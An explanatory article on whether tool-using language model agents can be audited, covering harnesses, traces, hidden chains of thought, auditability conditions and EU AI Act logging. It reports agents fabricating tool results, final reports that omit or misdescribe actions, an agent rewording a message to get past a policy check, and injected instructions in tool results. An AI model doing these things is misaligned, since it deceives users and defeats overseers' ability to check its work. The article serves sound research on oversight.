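# Auditable AI reasoning: what auditability requires, and whether tool-using language models can show steps that others can verify

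## How a tool-using language model reaches an answer, and what can be inspected

Auditable AI reasoning is the aim of building AI systems that leave enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to establish how they reached an answer. This aim has become practical because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also search the web, query databases and run code, often over many steps and with little supervision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists financial services and critical national infrastructure among the settings where such systems may work.

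A tool-using model's run can leave records made by ordinary software, reasoning the model wrote along the way, and citations in the answer. How each was produced determines what it can prove.

### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, typically a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In the basic procedure, a paragraph of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs. After "the cap is €250," the token "000" may have nearly all the probability, while after "the supplier" hundreds of continuations are plausible. Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different wording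 on a second try, and sometimes a different answer.

A language model converts incoming tokens into probabilities for the next token through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training fixes the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, and these stay the same from one question to the next. The model uses the weights and the particular text to compute activations, from which it calculates the next-token probabilities. Each layer produces a list of activations at each position in the text, often thousands of numbers long. Neither the weights nor the activations come with labels for what they represent. Activations at earlier positions also feed into the computation at later ones, so the written words are not the only thing that one step passes on to the next.

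Many current models write a good deal of text, called the chain of thought or stated reasoning, before they give an answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for the Claude models, a model may restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that do not hold up. Writing this text helps partly because every token of reasoning becomes input for the tokens after it, so all later steps can use an intermediate result once the model has written it down. The reasoning can be much longer than the answer. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, it accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens that the model produced.

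The model generates its chain of thought the same way as its answer, one token at a time, and usually in ordinary language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because an overseer can read the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. A chain of thought is text the model generates, not a direct record of its activations, so experiments are needed to determine how closely it reflects the computation.

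### Tool calls and retrieval

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. It cannot open a database, so the software around it does that. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this software the harness, meaning all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and read their results before answering.

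The harness places a description of each available tool in the model's input, including its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. When the model needs a tool, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which might contain the tool name `query_invoices`, a supplier and a year. The harness parses the request, runs the query, appends the result to the input as text and calls the model again. The model continues from the longer text with either another tool call or an answer. Anthropic gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model writes some reasoning and a request to a weather tool, receives the reply "20°C, sunny" and turns it into a sentence.

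The harness carries out the action outside the model, so software can record the query for an auditor regardless of what the model later writes about it. But the result reaches the model as more text in the same sequence, and in Anthropic's interface it comes in the same type of message as the user's own words. A figure from the company's ledger and a sentence from a stranger's web page therefore arrive in much the same form, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may treat text inside a tool result as an instruction.

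Retrieval is a search that returns passages from documents. The model can request it through a tool call, or the harness can run it before calling the model. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the search query the same way and returns the few passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The model uses these passages like any other text in its input, which does not include the rest of the collection. If the search returns one clause of a contract but misses a later amendment, the model works without the amendment.

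The harness also determines what stays in that input. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run grows too long, many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction preserved on average only 17% of users' constraints. They also cite a comparison of coding harnesses in which the same model used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. Describing the system that produced an answer therefore requires more than naming the model.

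### An example run

The following example is invented. A company buys services under a contract that caps how much the supplier can charge each year. An employee asks an agent whether the supplier's 2025 invoices exceeded the cap. The company runs the harness on its own computers and reaches the model over the internet through the developer's interface.

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the employee's question and descriptions of three tools: a contract search, an invoice database and a program runner.
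2. The model writes that it needs the cap and the invoice total, and that it will begin with the contract. It then writes a search request.
3. The harness runs the search and returns clause 7, which sets the cap for 2025 at €250,000.
4. The model writes a database query for the supplier's 2025 invoices.
5. The harness runs the query and returns 12 invoices, each with a date and an amount.
6. The model copies the 12 amounts into a short program that adds them up.
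7. The harness runs the program and returns the total, €262,400.
8. The model writes that €262,400 minus €250,000 is €12,400, so the invoices are over the cap.
9. The model answers that the invoices exceeded the cap by €12,400, and cites clause 7.

The stored record of such a run is called a trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace as including the instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls, tool outputs, intermediate claims and final response. For longer runs, it adds items such as memory operations and messages between agents.

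In this trace, the model copied 12 figures from one place to another in step 6, a program added them in step 7, and the model did the subtraction in step 8 by writing it out. A copying error in step 6 would have made the total wrong even if the program added correctly.

### What exists to inspect, and who sees it

The table shows what the run leaves behind, or could leave behind, and who is in a position to see it.

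| What exists | In the example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The instructions, tool descriptions and question, plus everything added at each later step | The company and the model's developer; the employee may see only the question |
| Stated reasoning | The explanatory text in steps 2 and 8 | The developer; the company typically receives a summary or nothing |
| Tool calls | The search, the query and the program | The company and the developer |
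| Tool results | Clause 7, the 12 invoices and the total | The company and the developer |
| Answer | The text of step 9 | Everyone involved |
| Activations | The numbers behind every token that the model wrote | Whoever runs the model, if they save them |

An outside auditor starts with at most the answer and depends on what the company and the developer hand over. The company can also inspect less when the tools run on the developer's own servers. According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the guide for the Grok models, the outputs of such tools are returned to the customer encrypted.

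*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common for one language model to monitor another. The monitor reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Unlike a developer, a customer who receives only a summary of the reasoning cannot give a monitor the full version.

### How much of the raw reasoning developers show

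According to their 2026 documentation, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all withhold the raw chain of thought of their hosted models and offer at most a summary.

Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. Anthropic sends the full reasoning only in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can send it back with the next request and the model can continue from it. On several recent models, Anthropic may also refuse a request that tries to get the model to include its internal reasoning in its answer.

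According to its guide as of June 2026, OpenAI likewise withholds GPT-5.5's raw reasoning and provides a summary only to customers who opt in. Google's *Gemini thinking* interface returns only the final output by default, with summaries on request and an encrypted representation of the reasoning alongside. Google charges for the full thoughts although it outputs only the summary. SpaceXSI shows summaries of Grok 4.7's reasoning and returns the reasoning itself in encrypted form.

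Access to Claude's reasoning has narrowed over time. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Later, the returned reasoning became empty by default. Anthropic says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety.

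Nothing in the technology requires a provider to hide a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks certain providers who host the model to return the raw chain of thought unless the customer opts out, and adds that its own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the raw reasoning and save the activations.

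A summary of a model's reasoning is easy to mistake for the reasoning itself. SpaceXSI's sample summary reads like someone working through a physics problem in the first person ("I need to find the speed when the projectile hits the ground"). Google Cloud's *Thinking* tells users of its studio they can see "the full thinking process", then describes the same material as thought summaries. When summaries are switched on, some Claude models also return progress notes for the person watching the agent, and Anthropic warns that these notes cannot be distinguished from summaries of the reasoning.

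Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas. That may well be true, but customers cannot check it because they do not have the raw text. Suppose that in step 8 the model had also written that it was unsure whether the cap included value-added tax. The company would learn of this doubt only if the summarising model kept it. The usage figures would show only how many tokens of reasoning the model had written.

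Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute. In the multi-step conversations that OpenAI describes, the system discards the reasoning tokens after each turn and keeps only the inputs and outputs. If the employee asked why the agent had relied on clause 7, the model would write its explanation without access to its original reasoning. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the input of its recent models by default, but the customer still cannot read it.

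### What an auditor could ask

A correct answer does not settle much about the run behind it. As Wang and colleagues point out, it does not reveal which evidence supported the claims or whether the tool calls were justified. The agent in the example could have missed one invoice, counted another twice and still landed on the right total. An auditor who wants more than the final figure could put these questions to the run:

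- What did the agent do? Did the harness really query the database for this supplier and this year, and did 12 invoices come back?
- Is the record sound? Could someone have changed the trace after the run, or could a step be missing from it?
- Why did the agent do it? Does the reasoning in steps 2 and 8 reflect what led the model to its answer?
- Are the steps valid? Do the 12 amounts add up to €262,400, and is that the right total to compare with the cap?
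- Do the sources bear out the answer? Does clause 7 set a cap of €250,000 for this supplier in 2025, and did the answer depend on the agent having retrieved it?

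## What auditability requires

An auditor can answer questions about a run only if the system left relevant evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a system as auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing establishes accountability by reconstructing what happened and determining whether the system followed the rules and, if it did not, who was responsible. A system that provides the necessary evidence is auditable even if nobody ever audits it.

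Observability is an engineering term for how much operators can see of a running system through its logs and dashboards. A useful dashboard may still omit who approved an action, or offer no protection against later edits. Explainability concerns why a model produced an output. A run can have a complete log even if nobody can explain the output. Transparency means disclosure to customers, regulators or the public. Publishing a model's test results is a form of transparency, but those results do not show what the model did in a particular customer's case.

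### The audit verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the result of an audit. In their account, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five slots, written V = (s, c, ν, r, σ):

- s is the action under audit.
- c is the context in which the action took place.
- ν is the finding that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it.
- r is the responsible person or component, or the chain of them.
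- σ is the guarantee that protects the supporting record against undetected changes.

In the example run, a full verdict on the invoice query might be that the agent read the supplier's 2025 invoices (s), on its first attempt and after a manager's approval (c), in compliance with the company's approval rule (ν), at the request of a named employee (r), according to a digitally signed log (σ). Each slot depends on a condition that the system has to meet.

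| Condition | Slot | What the record must provide | How it could fail in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | The actions that matter to the rules, in enough detail to reconstruct them | The log shows a database call but not the query or the rows returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | The phases of the run, including retries, approvals and handoffs | The harness blocked a first query, and the log shows only the second |
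| Policy checkability | ν | Every field needed to decide the rule mechanically | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | r | The chain from whatever carried out the action back to whoever asked for it | The log names the agent's account but not the employee |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Protection against undetected changes | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a sign |

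An auditor can misread an accurately recorded action if the log omits its context. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewords the message and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or one reworded to get around the check.

Evidence integrity supports the other four conditions, because an altered record can appear to satisfy all of them. Nian and colleagues argue informally for exactly five conditions, but do not prove that the list is complete. Each condition can fail while the others hold, and they fold other candidates into the five, except for privacy, which they treat as a limit on how to design an audit. They suggest that agents controlling physical machines might need more conditions.

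### Measures and thresholds

Nian and colleagues turn the conditions into a definition by attaching measures to them. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. If all three tool calls in the example run matter to the company's rules and the log lists all three, action coverage is 3/3, or 1. Record fidelity is the average share of the needed fields that survive. If reconstructing a call takes four fields (the tool, the time, the request and the result) and the log has only the tool and the time, record fidelity is 2/4, or 0.5. Such a log includes every action but lacks the detail needed to reconstruct any of them.

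Lifecycle coverage also needs two measures, the share of phases recorded and the amount of activity in the missing phases, because a record that covers 90% of the phases might lack one step or a thousand. The definition's other measures are the share of rules for which an auditor can determine compliance from the record, the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and an integrity grade that runs from no protection to digital signatures.

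Under this definition, a run is auditable with respect to a set of rules, a record and seven thresholds. The amount of unrecorded activity must not exceed its threshold, and the other six measures must reach theirs. The same run can be auditable for a rule on spending but not for a rule on approvals. Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to choose its thresholds and give no empirical guidance on where to set them.

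Passing the thresholds does not guarantee accountability. If a company has ten rules and requires 90% of them to be decidable, a run can pass even if the one undecidable rule is the one in dispute. Nian and colleagues therefore also require, for accountability, that the auditor can decide every relevant rule from the record alone and trace responsibility for each violation.

The measures are also easier to use in a test than in a dispute. Action coverage is the number of recorded actions divided by the number that took place. A developer who stages a run knows both numbers, but an auditor who arrives later has only the record and cannot count the actions missing from it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their measure for phases, which does not by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start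 and end of each phase may help.

### One missing field

The framework covers what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, rules that a machine can check against recorded fields. Each check has three possible outcomes: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide.

Their main formal result concerns the undecidable case. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule, and suppose the run contains at least one step whose record could help decide it. If some field in F is missing from the records of all such steps, the rule is undecidable from that record. The one-line proof is that deciding the rule requires the recorded fields, taken together, to include all of F.

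Take the rule "invoice data may be read only after a manager's approval". Deciding it requires the time at which the agent read the data, and whether a manager had approved the reading before then. Suppose the harness in the example run kept this log:

| Time | Tool | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Contract search | Annual cap for the supplier | Clause 7 |
| 10:02:19 | Invoice database | The supplier's 2025 invoices | 12 invoices |
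| 10:02:31 | Program runner | Add up 12 amounts | €262,400 |

The log would contain these same three entries whether a manager approved the query at 10:02:15 or nobody asked a manager at all, so a reader cannot tell from the log which happened. Ten thousand more entries with the same four columns would not help, and neither would a fuller description of the results.

The same gap prevents auditors from checking any other rule that depends on approval, such as a rule that employees may not approve their own requests or that an approval lapses after a day. It affects every run because the schema, which defines what the log can hold, has no field for approval. This is easy to fix early. The harness could record who approved what and when, and make an explicit entry when it found no approval, since a blank might also mean that the recorder failed. Later analysis cannot recover approval information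 that was not recorded anywhere.

Nian and colleagues say their result is not deep. It follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule, and it holds in practice only if the rule needs every field in F. If either a manager or the finance director may approve, a log that shows the director's approval is enough to establish that the rule was followed, even if it has no field for managers. A question that is undecidable from the log may also have an answer elsewhere, such as in an email from the manager. The auditor would then depend on the email system's record, which has to meet the same conditions.

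### Whether accountability depends on auditability

Nian and colleagues claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". Their argument rests on four premises, some of them implicit:

1. Holding someone to account for an agent's action requires establishing whether the action broke a rule and who was responsible.
2. An auditor has to establish this from evidence that would survive a dispute, not from guesswork.
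3. Once the run is over, such evidence exists only if the system produced and preserved it.
4. If any of the five conditions fails, part of the verdict is missing or untrustworthy.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows. Premises 1 and 2 largely spell out what Nian and colleagues mean by accountability, so most of the argument's factual claims are in premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is too strong as it stands, because banks, suppliers and database servers keep their own records. It becomes plausible if "the system" includes every record that the auditor can obtain and trust.

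Strict liability, the legal rule that a person must pay for certain kinds of harm whether or not they were at fault, challenges premise 1. Suppose such a rule covered AI agents, and the company's agent deleted a supplier's files from a shared folder. The folder's own access history might be enough to connect the deletion to the company, which would then have to pay without anyone needing to know whether the agent had broken an internal rule. If accountability means only that someone answers for the harm, it can exist without most of the verdict. But someone still has to trace the harm to this company's agent, and the company would need a fuller record to recover its money from the model's developer or the maker of a faulty tool.

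Another alternative to an audit is to judge agents by their outcomes, which works for rules about results. The employee could add up the 12 invoices by hand, and a company could stop using any agent whose answers were wrong too often. But the approval rule concerns conduct, and outcomes can't show whether an agent followed it, because an agent that read the invoices without permission would arrive at the same €12,400. Even when a harmful outcome is known, it may be unclear who or what was responsible. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an essay arguing that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, lists among that year's incidents a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. The tip alone is not enough to determine whether the instructions, the test environment or the model was at fault.

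Even a system that prevents violations needs records. If the harness blocks every unapproved query, an auditor still needs evidence that the block was active at the time and that nobody overrode it.

Privacy is another difficulty, because the law may forbid a company to keep the evidence. A full trace of the example run contains the supplier's invoices, and a trace from a hospital would contain medical records. Nian and colleagues list redaction and selective recording as possible remedies but do not establish which would preserve enough for an audit. Their result about missing fields helps narrow the conflict, because it also identifies what a company can safely leave out. An auditor checking the approval rule needs the time of the query and the details of the approval but not the invoice amounts, although checking the total does require them. If a rule depends on data that the company must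 delete, the harness could test the rule during the run and keep only the result, but an auditor would then have to trust the test.

The claim is therefore best read as one about conduct. To establish afterwards whether an agent followed a rule about how to act, someone needs surviving, trustworthy evidence of the action and its context. People can compensate for harm or judge the quality of answers with less evidence.

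### Rules about reasons

Many important rules concern what influences an agent's decisions rather than the actions a log records. Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants and forbids it to consider their nationality. The log shows that the agent opened an application stating the applicant's nationality, but not whether this affected the ranking, because an agent that ignored the nationality could make the same tool calls in the same order as one that marked the applicant down for it.

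A log can sometimes show that an agent did not use a forbidden factor. If the harness removed nationality from every application before the model received it, the model could not have used that field, although it might have inferred nationality from a name or a language. If the model did receive the forbidden factor, adding fields to the log would not show whether it affected the decision, because any influence would have occurred inside the model's computation, not in an action the harness carried out. An auditor could read the model's stated reasoning, but would first need to know whether it reflects that computation. The auditor could also change the nationality and run the agent again, which would give a different kind of evidence.

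Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural rules and list richer ones as an open problem. Their example of a richer rule is that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. This is hard to check because it depends on what the text means. A postcode and a date of birth may together identify someone, although neither does so alone. Still, the text is in the record, so a person could read it and judge. A rule about the agent's reasons poses a further problem, because even a complete log may not show a careful reader why the agent acted.

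### How auditable existing agents are

To show that current systems fall short, Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. They used Agent Audit, a program some of them had built, which searches source code for known patterns of security flaws without running the code. It returned 617 findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker steal data or run commands.

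These findings concern security and do not by themselves show whether a system is auditable. A program runner that executes whatever code the model writes is dangerous, but the harness around it may record every program and result, while a well-protected runner may record nothing. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, because a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. Their argument is convincing where an attacker could use a security flaw to reach the log or impersonate another component, but less so where the flaw lets an agent do something harmful that separate software then records accurately.

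The count may also overstate the number of real flaws. Nian and colleagues describe the scan as a conservative lower bound, but only 134 of the 617 findings fell in the tool's highest confidence tier. When they scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a later version of the tool, it returned 680 findings and automatically classed 615 as likely false positives. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but it shows how large the overstatement can be.

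Nian and colleagues judged that none of 11 earlier benchmarks, tools and frameworks addresses all five conditions, and that retries, approvals and protection against tampering receive the least attention. Their comparison covers what researchers have proposed, and they did not examine any commercial system. To test auditability directly, researchers would plant known violations in a working system, give auditors only its records and count how many verdicts they got right. Nian and colleagues have not carried out such an end-to-end audit.

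### Records of a run and records of a system

Some of the evidence an auditor needs dates from long before the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record of a model's whole life cycle, from the collection of training data to monitoring in use. It defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the decisions behind them. The trail would include data set and model versions, test results, who approved a release, and which exceptions they granted and why.

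Ojewale and colleagues describe a scenario in which a bank's chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after the launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended a product the bank's own underwriters consider unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the model was in use at the time, which instructions and settings were active, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. They observe that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

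In another scenario, a health system notices delayed follow-ups after clinicians used an AI assistant to draft their notes. Its reviewers need a history of many uses to see how the assistant's settings changed over time and how often clinicians accepted its drafts with few edits.

The invoice example shows why an auditor may need both kinds of record. Suppose an amendment had raised the cap to €270,000 and the agent's search missed it. The trace would show that the search returned only clause 7. It would not show that engineers had rebuilt the search index the week before and left out all amendments, or who had approved the change. A life-cycle trail could show both, but would contain nothing about this employee's question. Nian and colleagues point out that the event types proposed by Ojewale and colleagues include the start of further training and the completion of a deployment, but not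 tool calls or retries.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend treating instructions, search indexes and tool descriptions as versioned items, with an author and date for each change. If the trace of a run records the versions in use, an auditor can find the people who approved them. This history will often span more than one company. The bank did not train the underlying model, so it depends on the model's developer for the earlier part.

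### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it.

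The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
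| Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26(11) | Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |

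None of the logging duties applies yet. Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The duties would probably never apply to the invoice check, because Annex III does not list checking a supplier's bills.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act describes the purpose of logs in more detail than their content. Logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. For most systems the article does not list specific fields, and it does not mention protection against alteration. A log could plausibly satisfy it without showing whether a company's approval rule was followed.

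Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the exception. Its logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match, and an auditor can use the recorded identities to check that they did.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together in high-risk settings, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight that system logs miss. The wording of Article 12 also allows narrower interpretations.

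The retention rules also have limits. *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for providers. A complaint like the one in the mortgage scenario could arrive after a company had lawfully deleted the logs. The deployer's duty applies only to logs under its control, so it would not cover raw reasoning that the model's developer withholds.

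Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone this article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the whole Act, not just the logging duties. If a bank refuses someone a loan in December 2026, that person therefore cannot be sure of having the right yet.

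BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A good log would help a bank describe the system's role, for example that an agent retrieved the applicant's payment history and proposed a refusal, which an employee confirmed. But if the applicant suspects that their nationality counted against them, the bank has to explain what influenced the proposal, and the log of actions does not contain that.

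## What the software recorded and what the model reported

The bank may well find a reason for the refusal in the trace, because language models often write one. A sentence such as "the payment history is too short" can appear next to the agent's tool calls in the same file, with the same kind of timestamp. But the two are not equally strong evidence, because software carried out and recorded the tool calls, while the sentence is the model's own account of its decision.

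### Three origins of a record

Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of record by how they are produced. An instrumented record is one the harness writes during the run, such as an entry showing that the database returned 12 invoices. An inferred record is a judgement that a person or another model makes afterwards, such as that clause 7 supports the answer. A declared record is the agent's report about itself, such as its citation of clause 7. Wang and colleagues consider declared records the weakest, because an agent can cite a passage that does not support its claim.

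They attach these labels to the links in a graph of the run. The graph's nodes are artifacts and events. An artifact, such as a clause or an invoice, has content that an auditor can compare with other content. An event, such as a search, has an actor and a start and end time. A log might put step 5's database call and its result on one line. The graph records the call as an event and the 12 invoices as an artifact, with a link showing that the call generated the invoices. There are nine kinds of link, in four families.

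| Family | Links | Example | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | The database call generated the 12 invoices | Instrumented |
| Cause | Trigger, depend on | The program would have been different with other invoices | Inferred, though the harness can log a trigger such as an automatic retry |
| Derivation | Derive | The amounts in the program are copies of those on the invoices | Inferred or declared |
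| Support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Clause 7 bears out the claim that the cap is €250,000 | Inferred or declared |

The contract search came before the invoice query, but this doesn't show that the query depended on the search. The agent might have written the same query without it.

Keeping the families apart lets the graph show that something influenced an answer without justifying it. Suppose the search had also returned a page from an expired contract, and the agent took the €250,000 figure from it. The log would show that the model received both pages. Running the agent again without the old page might show that the answer depended on it, even though an expired contract cannot support a claim about 2025.

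In the example run, a single step often contains more than one kind of record.

| Step | Instrumented | Declared | Left to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The input that the harness sent | | |
| 2 | The search request | The agent needs the cap and the total, and will begin with the contract | Whether this plan led to the request |
| 3 | The search ran and returned clause 7 | | Whether clause 7 is the right clause |
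| 4 | The database query | | Whether the query fits the question |
| 5 | The query ran and returned 12 invoices | | Whether 12 is all of them |
| 6 | The text of the program | | Whether its amounts match the invoices |
| 7 | The program ran and returned €262,400 | | Whether this is the right total to compare with the cap |
| 8 | The model wrote this text | The invoices are €12,400 over the cap | Whether the subtraction is right |
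| 9 | The answer as delivered | Clause 7 is the source for the cap | Whether clause 7 supports the answer |

Even a record made by the software proves only a limited amount. The record of step 5 shows what the database returned, but it doesn't prove that the supplier sent those invoices or that none are missing.

### Why a logged reason is still a declaration

A log of a model's reasoning is good evidence of what the model wrote, but much weaker evidence that what it wrote is true. The harness can establish that the model wrote "I need the cap first" just before its search request, but not that this consideration caused the request. Wang and colleagues therefore treat any link that an auditor infers from a stated reason as declared. They point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

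To make these declarations more informative, some harness designs require a reason with every tool call. The model has to choose a type from a short list, such as gathering information, changing something or checking finished work, and add a sentence about the call's purpose. If either is missing, the harness rejects the call. In the example, the invoice query might have the type "gathering information" and the reason "find the 2025 total to compare with the cap".

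This helps an auditor because the model writes the reason before it sees the result, so it cannot tailor the reason to the outcome. Software can also compare the type with the request. If a call labelled as gathering information would delete a file, the harness can refuse it. A company could require a manager's approval for every call labelled as making a change, provided the harness also catches mislabelled calls.

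The reason is still only the model's own report. The harness can require the model to write one and can check that the query only reads data, but it can't check that the stated reason is what actually led to the call. A model that queried the wrong supplier could give an equally sensible reason.

### How much of a run the agent reports

Many users read only the message an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these final messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. They matched each claim in a message to the action it described and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. When they gave a language model only the final message and asked it to reconstruct how many actions of each type the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

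Low coverage can be reasonable, since few readers want a list of every file the agent opened. But coverage was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so readers cannot use low coverage as a warning sign. Also, the further the agent departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan, so a report may partly describe what the agent planned rather than what it did.

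Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how often the reports were false. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, and the human coder accepted only 36. They drew no conclusion from the measure. The disagreement also shows how unreliable an inferred record can be.

### Reports of actions that never happened

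The clearest conflict is when an agent reports an action that the harness never carried out. Suppose that in step 6 the model writes its program and then continues in the same output, "The program returned €262,400, so the invoices are over the cap." The harness takes this as the final answer and never runs the program. The total could still be right if the model added correctly. The employee would see the same answer as before, but the log would have no entry for the program runner.

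Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 33,583 traces from 13 mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, so software could recompute what nearly all of the tools should have returned. It could then check which calls the agent had made, with what inputs, and whether the values in the answer came from the right results.

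Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its answer presented a result as coming from a tool. The fabrication rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These rates are lower bounds, since the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged.

The harness was much of the cause. Of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call, 462 contained a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The harness gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run before carrying out the request. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% with an interface built for tool calls. The rates therefore apply to particular combinations of model and harness, and are weak evidence of how often current agents fabricate results.

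A smaller pilot tested whether simulated tools had inflated the problem. Four OpenAI models each attempted 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a program runner. They gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The difference was well within the 10-percentage-point margin Gurram had set in advance. For GPT-4.1 alone, the rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a gap of more than 10 points. The pilot used a different set of tasks, and its definition of the problem could also include answers given from memory.

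Readers can easily misjudge an agent's answers without the tool records. Three people marked the answers in 100 of the traces as right or wrong by comparing them with short descriptions of the task, and they agreed closely with one another. Their majority verdict differed from the software's in 18 cases. Gurram checked these against the recomputed tool results, which supported the software's verdict in 16 cases and the people's in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

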